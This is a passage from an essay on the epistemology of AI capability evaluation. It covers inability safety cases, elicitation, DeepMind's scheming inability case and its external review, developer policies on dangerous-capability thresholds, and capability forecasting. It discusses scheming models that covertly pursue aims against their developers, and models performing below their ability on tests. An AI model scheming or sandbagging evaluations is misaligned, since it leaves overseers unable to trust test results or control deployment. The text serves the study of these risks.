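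Other theories divide capability into skills. Working out 3 + 4 − 1 takes both addition and subtraction. A model that has both skills may still slip, and one that lacks a skill may guess correctly. If, for example, the chance of a slip is 10 percent and the chance of a lucky guess is 20 percent, a correct answer multiplies the odds that the model has both skills by 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5.

Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the same answers from seven models on eight tasks. Average scores and item response theory generally ranked the models in the same order, but other conclusions depended on the theory. One model was equally accurate on two tasks, yet its estimated ability was lower on the task with easier questions. Some models did badly at recommending films. Under one theory, this could be explained only by lower social reasoning scores. Under another, some of the errors could be attributed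 to a lack of general knowledge, so the social reasoning scores were markedly higher.

They also think theories designed for people need changing before anyone applies them to AI. Those theories treat errors as random, but a language model's errors depend systematically on things like wording, and most benchmarks phrase each question in only one way.

One objection is that engineers use benchmarks as quick tools for comparing versions of a model, and don't need a theory of capability to do that. Another is that a score only needs to predict how a system will do in real use. Jo and Wilson accept both uses, but answer that people often reuse scores to make broader claims. Their point seems right for any claim about what a model *can* do. A regulator who concludes from a score that a model can or can't do something dangerous needs a theory of capability, even if an engineer choosing the higher-scoring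 version doesn't.

Harding and Sharadin's account is one such theory. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses another, in which a capability is a hidden property that comes in degrees. Comparing a system's level of the capability with the demands of a task explains and predicts whether the system succeeds. This is useful for predicting performance on new tasks, while under Harding and Sharadin's definition a system either has or lacks the capability to do a particular task.

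### What counts against the account

Lehrer's red candy problem also arises for AI models. Suppose training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, so under the account it can produce hate speech, even though training seems to have removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge the problem and point to a repair that Mandelkern and colleagues proposed in 2017, which requires that some action leading to success be practically available. For a language model, they measure availability by the probability of producing suitable text. This handles the case where training works perfectly, but it doesn't settle how low the probability must be before the ability is gone.

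It can also be hard to say what best explains an output. If two capabilities would produce the same outputs under all conditions, such as understanding sentences and tracking which words tend to occur together, no change to the input will distinguish them. Harding and Sharadin accept this and say that researchers may need to look inside the model. In translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so there are few cases where the second half of their test can be applied. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) adds that when a model succeeds at some tasks but fails at others that the same general capacity should cover, something may be masking the capacity, or the model may have only a few narrower ones.

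The account also sets no fixed threshold for reliability. Harding and Sharadin let the threshold vary with the task, since a single instance of a harmful behaviour may be worrying. Like many useful words, "can" is therefore vague, and two people could agree about every output and still disagree about whether the model has the capability.

A more serious worry is that the account may let too much count as a background condition. It excludes a prompt that contains the answer, because a model that repeats the answer isn't directed at the task. But suppose a long prompt explains a method of addition, and the model follows it correctly for any two numbers. Its outputs pass the test, so on this account it could add all along, though someone else might say that the prompt taught it to add. Harding and Sharadin say that teaching the method through training produces a new model, but they treat teaching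 it in a prompt as a background condition, even if the resulting answers are the same. Their account also makes capabilities easier to establish than to rule out, since one good prompt can be enough to reveal a capability and nobody can try every prompt.

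## Can tests show that a system lacks a capability?

To have a capability, a system needs to succeed reliably under only some conditions. To lack it, the system must fall short under all of them. If c stands for the background conditions of a test, such as the wording of a prompt or the tools supplied, the two claims have different logical forms:

- The system has the capability: for some c, it succeeds reliably under c.
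- The system lacks the capability: for every c, it does not succeed reliably under c.

A good demonstration can establish that a system has a capability. If a delivery robot climbs a staircase twenty times with nobody steering it, it can climb stairs. But a robot that falls twenty times on wet stairs may be able to climb dry ones, and one that also falls on dry stairs may climb them after an engineer changes its settings. However many conditions testers try, the system might succeed under one they haven't tried.

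The asymmetry comes from the word "every", so it shrinks when a claim covers fewer conditions. Suppose a building has three staircases, and the owner wants to know only whether the robot, on its factory settings, can climb any of them when they are dry. Someone can test it many times on all three and answer the question either way.

### Lower bounds without upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) apply this asymmetry to AI in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that tests can set a lower bound on what a system can do, but not an upper bound.

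Even the lower bound applies only to tasks like those in the test. If a system answers 60 percent of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly, testers can expect a similar score on other questions from that set. Real attacks don't come from a standard set, so the system might do much better or worse in practice.

The argument against treating test results as upper bounds on capability is that nobody has a principled way to tell whether a test has brought out the best a system can do. In one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of software flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A system that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task might also learn the missing parts from material in its prompt.

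Testers can also fail to look for a capability at all. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) points out that models sometimes have capabilities that no researcher has noticed.

Developers have since accepted part of this argument. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, treats the result of any one round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) makes the stronger claim that behavioural tests alone can't provide enough assurance for high-stakes decisions.

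None of these writers thinks a model's failure on a test proves it lacks a capability, but they differ over how much evidence failure provides. Barnett and Thiergart say failure alone is not strong evidence of absence, but they allow an exception for misuse. To show that criminals couldn't get dangerous help from a model, evaluators need only be better than the criminals at drawing out what it can do. Evaluators may have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training and the means to train it further. They lose these advantages if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that define it. Barnett and Thiergart thought evaluators could meet the standard for misuse in principle, but that the tests of 2024 did not.

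### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a system has the same chance p of succeeding on every trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of failing all n trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest success rate that n failures leave reasonably open, set that chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If a system fails all 100 trials, we can be 95 percent confident that its success rate is below about 3 percent. After 1,000 trials with no successes, the bound is about 0.3 percent. The approximation is less accurate when there are few trials. For ten trials it gives 30 percent, while the exact bound is 26 percent.

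"With 95 percent confidence" means that if the true rate were above the bound, a run with no successes would happen less than 5 percent of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95 percent probability of being below the bound. That probability also depends on how likely success seemed before the test.

How much the bound matters depends on how often the system would have to succeed. If having the capability means succeeding at least half the time, ten failures are strong evidence against it under the conditions tested. A system that good would fail ten times in a row only about one time in a thousand. But for some dangerous tasks, a single success is enough to cause harm. A system with a 3 percent success rate, which 100 failures only just rule out, would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once in another 100 attempts.

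The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. If GPT-4 Turbo had failed 1,000 times with the first supporting software, its success rate with that software would almost certainly have been below 0.3 percent, but the testers would still have known nothing about its success rate with the better software. Similarly, a hundred attempts at one problem show how rarely the system solves that particular problem, not others of the same kind.

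### How much a failed test should change a belief

A failed test is strong evidence that a system lacks a capability only if a system with that capability would probably have passed. Similarly, a glance into a room is enough to learn that there is no elephant in it, but is poor evidence that there is no mouse, because a mouse would be easy to miss.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a system has a certain capability. The system takes a test and fails. To keep the sums simple, assume that a system without the capability always fails. The rule for updating gives

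probability capable after failure = 0.3f / (0.3f + 0.7),

where f is the chance that a capable system would fail the test.

| Chance that a capable system fails (f) | Calculation | Probability that the system is capable after all |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.15 / 0.85 | about 0.18 |
| 5 percent | 0.015 / 0.715 | about 0.02 |

The evaluator should still put the chance that the system has the capability at more than one in six after the weaker test, but at about one in fifty after the stronger one.

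Repeating the weaker test might help, depending on why a capable system would fail it. If a capable system's failures were independent, five in a row would reduce the probability that the system is capable to about 0.013. But if a capable system fails because the testers have left out a tool it needs, it will fail every time they leave out the tool. Failures after the first then provide no further evidence, and the probability stays at 0.18.

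The hardest number to find is f, the chance that a capable system fails the test. A robot maker can estimate it by testing 100 robots that are known to climb stairs and counting how many fail. Someone testing a new AI model for an ability that no earlier model had can't do this, because no models are known to have the ability. They can check whether their methods bring out other abilities that the model is known to have, but they still have to judge how far that result applies to the new ability.

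### Bringing out the best performance

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out a system's best performance. Strong elicitation lowers f, so a failure is more informative.

OpenAI requires its testers to use a model's most capable settings, the best supporting software available, and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If the company plans to release the weights, the testers should also train the model further, because attackers could do the same.

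Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had similar requirements. It also required testers to explain why a test gave the result it did, and to check that a failure came from the model and not from a fault in the test. An explanation can support a much wider conclusion than the failure itself. If an engineer finds that the robot fell because the steps are higher than its legs can reach, they can conclude that it will fall on other stairs that high, which they couldn't conclude from twenty unexplained falls.

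In Barnett and Thiergart's example, an evaluator who had tested GPT-4 Turbo with only the first supporting software would have badly underestimated it. If the better software had failed too, the reason might have been that the model lacked the ability or that nobody had yet written the right software.

Testers sometimes omit even well-known techniques. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy updates that some of its 2024 tests did not let the model make several attempts and keep the best, or did not ask it to reason step by step. The company thought these tests were unlikely to have missed much.

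Techniques for eliciting capabilities also improve over time, so the case that a model lacks a capability can weaken even if the model stays the same. Anthropic therefore planned in 2025 to reassess a model once six months of improvements in these techniques had accumulated.

### Inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) observes that AI developers were relying mainly on inability arguments, which have this form:

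1. To cause a certain harm in this setting, the system would need a certain capability.
2. The system lacks that capability.
3. So the system can't cause that harm in this setting.

To build such an argument, developers work out which capabilities the harm would require and how these depend on one another. They then design tasks that measure each capability, run the tests, and use the results to estimate how likely it is that the system can do each task.

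Developers can sometimes establish the second step without testing. The same paper gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Anyone who knows how GPT-2 was built and trained can work out that it can't process audio. This conclusion covers only GPT-2 itself, since a user could connect it to a program that turns speech into text. The paper warns that a lack of tools becomes weaker evidence that a system lacks a capability as systems become more autonomous, because a system might obtain the tools without its developer's help.

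In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The argument concerned severe damage from scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that conflict with the developer's intentions. DeepMind argued that to do such damage, a scheming model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances. DeepMind then used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these capabilities.

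This kind of argument has a safety margin because it holds if the model lacks either capability. Suppose, for illustration, that the tests leave a 10 percent chance that the model has each capability. If the two chances are independent, the chance that it has both is 1 percent. But if a single flaw in the testing could have hidden both capabilities, the chance could be as high as 10 percent.

Six outside reviewers examined the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. For each claim, they asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They answered in words because they thought that numbers would be too subjective and that the tests overlapped too much.

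The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did not reliably show these capabilities on DeepMind's own tests. They found only weak support for the claim that matters for safety, that Gemini lacked the capabilities in real use. The situational awareness tests covered a narrow range, and the stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested. DeepMind had also not made clear whether the argument covered only the model or also the tools and accumulated information the model might have in use. If Gemini had performed below its ability, its failures would be weaker evidence that it lacked the capabilities, and the reviewers found no proof that ruled this out.

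The reviewers also doubted the first step of the argument. DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers replied with two accidents that required no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the loss was below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which was $1 billion in losses or at least 100 deaths. CrowdStrike's error passed that threshold, costing an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone.

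The reviewers judged DeepMind's argument by the standard for deciding whether to deploy a system, but they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for that purpose or only as research. They had little contact with the company and deliberately looked for faults. They also praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning unusually clearly, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field. The argument still gives its conclusion weak support, but a developer would need other evidence before relying on that conclusion.

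### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

Testing can leave a developer unable to show either that a dangerous capability is present or that it is absent. The developer then needs a rule about which to assume. The rule could require safeguards only once somebody has demonstrated the capability, which means none are required while the question is open. It could instead require safeguards until somebody has made a good case that the capability is absent.

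Anthropic had adopted the second rule by May 2025. Before using only its standard protections, it had to show that a model was unlikely to reach any of several danger thresholds. If it couldn't show this for a threshold, it would treat the model as having passed it. The company expected that it might have to do this for long periods with models that had not been shown to be close to a threshold.

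Anthropic applied the rule that month to its new model, Claude Opus 4. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had not determined whether the model required stronger protections, but could not rule it out. Claude Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on related tasks, and some outside testers said that its performance differed in kind from that of any model they had tested before. Anthropic added the protections and said that it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

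The company did rule out the need for the next level of protection, which it associated with a model that could substantially help state weapons programmes. So it thought its evidence was good enough to show that the model lacked one capability but not another. This is reasonable if the model was far below the higher threshold and close to the lower one, because a moderate improvement in elicitation could then change only the conclusion about the lower threshold.

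A developer can have good reason to add safeguards even if it believes the capability is absent, because a small chance of great harm can justify a precaution, as with the buyer's untested robot. If a capable model without safeguards would cause $1 billion of harm on average, the 2 percent chance of capability that remains after a strong test still means an expected loss of $20 million.

Anthropic asked only whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely available techniques. If the rule had demanded certainty, critics could rightly object that it would require every possible safeguard for every model, because nobody can rule anything out completely. A fallibilist can accept this standard of evidence, though people may disagree about when a model has met it.

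Anthropic found the standard harder to apply as its models improved. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. But it said that confidently ruling this out required judgments "more subjective than we would like". So it didn't rely on those judgments alone, and also published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage.

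Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote its policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research organisation, earlier versions had committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, no longer contains the general rule that a model counts as having passed a threshold unless the company shows otherwise. It recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that its systems won't cause catastrophic harm, but Anthropic doesn't commit to following that recommendation regardless of what its competitors do. The company explained that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace.

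Anthropic keeps part of its old approach. It promises to keep protections at least as strong as those it introduced with Claude Opus 4. If it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay development or deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Stronger measures apply if sabotage by AI systems is plausible, but for automated research they apply only if Anthropic determines that its models have reached the threshold. The argument Anthropic recommends can rest on safeguards as well as on the model lacking a dangerous capability, so a developer whose model has such a capability could still make it.

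OpenAI's 2025 framework has a more permissive rule. If a model's scores on automated tests stay below levels set in advance, an internal advisory group may conclude that the model lacks the capability, though it can also ask for more evidence. This rule is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's view that test results are only lower bounds on capability, unless the company sets those levels low enough to allow for higher scores under better elicitation. OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

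OpenAI acted before it was sure whether its unreleased model Astra had a critical cyber capability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest level of concern for cybersecurity. It tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that it was requiring its strictest security safeguards because the model might have the capability. On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did have it.

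Waiting for that conclusion would have left Astra under weaker safeguards for more than three weeks. We can't tell from one such case how often models turn out to have a capability that their developer can't rule out. Anthropic had not settled the question about Claude Opus 4 when it released that model.

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before public release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the review assesses whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Both companies, then, still have to argue for safety in many cases, but they don't always have to show that a model lacks a capability. Each company also largely judges its own argument.

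### Which absences people can know

Fallibilists hold that we can know something without ruling out every possible error. On this view, we can know that a system lacks a capability even though its failure on a test proves nothing about untried conditions. The belief must still be true, well supported, and not true merely by luck.

Strong elicitation helps with the last requirement. If a system with the capability would almost certainly have passed the test, evaluators who believe the capability is absent would probably not believe this if it were present. After a weak test, they might believe it either way. Their belief is also unsafe if a small change that someone could easily have tried would have revealed the capability. Evaluators who never looked for such a change were lucky if none exists.

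People can sometimes know quite easily that a system lacks a capability. An engineer can know that a robot with small fixed wheels and no way to lift itself can't climb a staircase, and someone who understands GPT-2 can know that it doesn't process audio. After enough trials, a tester can know that a particular version of a model, with particular tools and settings, rarely or never solves a certain kind of problem.

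Evaluators can also know that a system lacks a capability under a wider range of conditions if it falls far short of that capability. Before Anthropic rewrote its policy, it considered a model unable to automate its research if the model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This inference is sound if automating research requires those skills and the model lacks them. Whether research requires them needs checking, because the tasks that are hard for AI systems aren't always the ones that are hard for people.

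Claims about misuse are easier to support when they concern people with limited skills and money. If expert evaluators with better access have tried hard and failed to get dangerous help from a model, they may know that an amateur couldn't get it with the methods available at the time. They would need much more evidence to know the same about a government with its own experts and a stolen copy of the weights.

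Evaluators can rarely know from failed tests alone that a system near a threshold lacks a capability under every possible condition. After 1,000 failed attempts, they may know that the system never succeeded with the methods used, and may reasonably think that it probably lacks the capability. Reporting those methods with the result lets readers see which claim the failures support.

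## Can anyone know that a system will acquire a capability?

Testers can sometimes know that the delivery robot can't climb stairs now. Whether it will learn to climb them depends on what engineers discover, and the philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict what people will discover.

### Popper's argument and the wheel

Popper was attacking the belief that social science can foretell the course of history. Mises Wire gives his argument in three steps:

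1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational methods, how human knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

According to the summary in You On AI Encyclopedia's *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper supports the second step by arguing that if people could predict what they will know tomorrow, they would already know it today. Future machine capabilities depend on future knowledge even more directly than history does, so the argument should apply to them too.

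Alasdair MacIntyre made a similar point with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). In the Stone Age, one person tells another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict an invention that depends on a radically new concept, since predicting it involves explaining the concept.

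Both arguments are about the content of a discovery. Compare two predictions that someone in the Stone Age might have made:

- Somebody will discover that discs turning on an axle make heavy loads easy to move.
- Somebody will discover an easier way to move heavy loads.

Only the first reveals the discovery. People often predict that someone will solve a problem without knowing how. If a woman has finished the newspaper crossword every day for years, her husband can be confident that she will finish tomorrow's, even though he doesn't know any of the answers.

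People can also describe a machine long before anyone can build it, as they did with flying machines for centuries before the Wright brothers flew theirs in 1903. Most claims about capabilities name a task, such as climbing stairs, and leave the method open, so MacIntyre's argument doesn't apply to them. It does rule out predicting capabilities that nobody can yet describe, so no one in the Stone Age could have predicted that a machine would write software.

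Popper didn't think he had ruled out every prediction about society. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his preface, where he accepts that economists, for example, can predict that "certain developments will take place under certain conditions". Similarly, an engineer can predict what a robot would do with longer legs.

Someone who predicts a new capability needs grounds for thinking that a method exists, that people will find it in time, and that they will choose to use it. The existence of a method can't be assumed, as it can for a crossword, which is composed to have a solution. Alchemists tried to make gold by chemistry, for example, but no chemical method could do it.

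### Four kinds of grounds

The best grounds for expecting a system to acquire a capability are usually that a similar system already has it. If a rival's robot of the same size and weight climbs stairs, a method exists. The remaining doubt is how similar the two cases are. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test by the research organisation Epoch AI in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backward from security fixes that had not yet reached users. The researchers couldn't get this result with the Chrome browser, though they thought that better prompting or a stronger model might. The Firefox result is a close precedent for predicting that a later model will break into Chrome, but Chrome may be enough harder to attack that the prediction fails.

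The human brain is a more distant precedent for any mental task that people can do. It shows that a physical system can do the task, but gives little idea of when a machine will.

The next best basis for predicting a capability is a known mechanism that needs only more resources. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, biologists could already sequence short stretches of DNA. They planned to sequence the whole human genome within 15 years, and they announced its completion in 2003. Such predictions go wrong when something besides money and time is missing.

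A measured trend is weaker, because someone can extrapolate it without knowing what causes it or when it will stop. Expert opinion comes last, because experts mostly rely on the other three kinds of grounds. For example, Faster, Please!'s *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor without human help. Clark's estimate deserves more weight than an outsider's if he has seen evidence that outsiders haven't. Otherwise, its weight depends mostly on the reasons he can give for it.

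This order has exceptions. A long and steady trend can be better evidence than a precedent that is similar only on the surface.

### What more computing buys

Much of the confidence that AI will improve comes from scaling laws, which relate a language model's performance to the resources used to train it. They belong to the second kind of grounds, since they describe what happens when developers put more resources into the same kind of training.

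During training, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

L(N, D) = E + A / N<sup>α</sup> + B / D<sup>β</sup>

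Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

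1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94 (allowing for rounding).

With ten times as many parameters and tokens, which takes about a hundred times as much computing, the loss falls to 1.81. The typical probability that the model gives to the right token, e<sup>−L</sup>, rises from about 14 percent to about 16 percent. Researchers at Epoch AI later re-fitted the data and got different constants. With those constants, the same step lowers the loss from 1.97 to 1.89. The exact numbers are uncertain, but both fits give a smooth, gradual improvement.

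According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company used a formula of this type to predict the model's final loss shortly after training began. It based the prediction on smaller models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing, and the prediction was accurate. This is a good candidate for knowledge of the future, and the kind of conditional prediction that Popper allowed. OpenAI could know roughly how well GPT-4 would predict text without knowing what it would learn.

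Particular abilities are harder to predict, because the loss is an average over a huge number of tokens and one ability may affect very few of them. Suppose an ability matters for one token in a million, and the model's probability of getting such tokens right rises from one in a thousand to almost one. The model now excels at a task it almost always failed, but its average loss has fallen by only ln(1,000) / 1,000,000, or about 0.000007, which is too small to notice on a graph.

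### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. One of their examples was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters, when their scores jumped. If many abilities appear this way, developers could accurately predict their next model's loss and still be surprised by what it can do.

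Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task takes ten steps, a model has the same chance of getting each one right, and only a completely correct answer counts:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.1 percent |
| 80 percent | 11 percent |
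| 90 percent | 35 percent |
| 95 percent | 60 percent |
| 99 percent | 90 percent |

A model may improve steadily at each step of a task while its score on the whole task stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 percent of the apparently emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, GPT-3's improvement looked gradual.

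This helps a forecaster who can measure the individual steps. But users often need the whole answer to be right, since a program with one wrong line may not run. A jump in the score can therefore reflect a real jump in the system's usefulness. Partial credit also doesn't remove every jump. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their training loss fell below a certain value, even with continuous scoring.

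Later researchers have mostly studied which abilities people can forecast, and how far ahead. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed earlier data in 2025 and found that performance on practical tasks closely followed a simple scaling law in only 39 percent of cases. Small changes in the setup could alter the pattern. Later that year, Jakub Krajewski and colleagues got better results by fitting a formula directly to task accuracy instead of predicting the loss and then using it to predict accuracy. But they kept the ratio of training data to parameters fixed, and developers often change much more than that between models.

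Another approach is to measure how long a task a system can handle, without considering its training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of the longest time horizon of any model at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

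The forecast depends on which of these doubling times is right. Going from two hours to a working month of 160 hours requires an 80-fold increase in the horizon, or about 6.3 doublings. That would take 3.6 years at 210 days per doubling and 2.3 years at 135 days.

Forecasters also have to specify what time horizon would amount to the ability they care about. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had used METR's measurements to predict when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged that it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to that level of ability, or whether any finite one does.

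They preferred to start from uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's engineers. They estimated how long uplift minus 1 takes to double and extrapolated from that. If AI made engineers 1.5 times as fast and the doubling time were six months, uplift after 18 months would be 1 + 0.5 × 2<sup>3</sup>, or 5. Uplift is closer to the ability in question, but somebody still has to decide how much uplift is enough.

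### A line on Epoch's index

On a graph of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where GPT-5 scores 150, Epoch AI drew a straight line through the 13 reasoning models that held the record when they came out, from September 2024 to June 2026. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. With *t* as the number of years since 12 September 2024, the line is roughly

best score = 137.3 + 14.2 × *t*.

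On 12 November 2026, *t* was about 2.17, which gives a forecast of 168. Epoch AI's range for that date, which should contain the next record-setting model 90 percent of the time, was 164.5 to 174.1. The forecast used data from 1 September.

On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, six points above the line and at the top of the range. At 14.2 points a year, the line wouldn't have reached 174 until about April 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon matched the score. Even the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169, was above the line's value for November.

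It isn't clear that progress has sped up permanently. Bogaart and colleagues call Fable's score "just one data point", though Astra's score has since provided a second. Epoch AI had also just changed how it calculates scores, which moved the stronger models' scores by about one point on average. A change of that size could put a score of 174 inside or outside the range.

The trend has changed before. Among models without reasoning, the record rose by about 6 points a year. Extending that older trend to November 2026 gives about 146, which is 28 points too low, an error larger than the 24-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Another analysis by Epoch AI puts the change of pace in April 2024, several months before the first reasoning models came out, so the change is hard to date even with hindsight.

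Epoch AI's 90 percent range accounts for error in the scores and for the scatter of models around the trend line, but not for a change in the trend, so the chance that the next record falls outside the range is higher than 10 percent. Popper thought that people who extend historical trends often mistake them for laws. Farnam Street quotes his view that a causal explanation of an event requires both universal laws and the particular conditions in which they applied. A trend continues only while the conditions behind it last, and some of the conditions behind this one are already changing. According to Bogaart and colleagues, quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with about 6 times in 2023.

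### A higher score or a named ability

The trend supports the claim that the best score will be higher a year from now. The record will be about 188 by November 2027 if the pace stays at 14 points a year, and about 180 if it drops to 6. The claim is true in both cases, and it requires only that one model beat the present record by any margin. After the first reasoning model, the record was broken 12 times in 21 months.

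Even so, a similar prediction, that a model would beat GPT-4's March 2023 record within a year, would only just have come true. Claude 3 Opus was the first to beat it, almost a year later and by only 0.3 points, which is much less than the uncertainty in either score. Many more companies are releasing strong models today, so such a prediction now looks safer. News of an agreed halt to development would be a defeater for it.

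Knowing that a system will have a specific ability by a specific date is harder, because the index doesn't show which tasks a system with a given score will be able to do. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on the hardest group, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent on its second version. These models are 12.5 points apart on Epoch AI's index, which is less than a year's progress along the line. A forecaster who predicted the index correctly would still have needed to know the score at which models could solve these problems.

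A model can also do worse at real work than its index score suggests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index. Someone who knew in August that a model would score 174 on the index in November could easily have guessed wrong about its abilities in both mathematics and office work.

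### How forecasters have done

Some of the best-known predictions about AI came true much later than expected or not at all. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which they still could not do in 1985.

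Simon's enthusiasm had some basis. He and Newell had written programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles, and he believed that these programs worked much like human thinking. If he had been right, the rest might have required only more computing and programming. But nobody had shown that the same methods would work on harder and messier problems, and mostly they didn't.

A later example comes from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employed radiologists in 2021, and many places had a shortage of them.

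Recent forecasts that got numbers wrong have erred in both directions. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonably compelling arguments that AI would reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. Progress was only about 50 percent faster than its historical rate, and AI didn't reach that horizon by then. By mid-2026, Faster, Please! reported that the latest models finished jobs that would take an engineer more than a working day, so the expected date was wrong, but not by much.

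The best evidence that people have been too cautious comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records on earlier questions, and 80 experts on the risks in question. In 2025 the institute compared their forecasts with what had happened. The table shows the average probability that each group had given to four AI results that occurred.

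| Result by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

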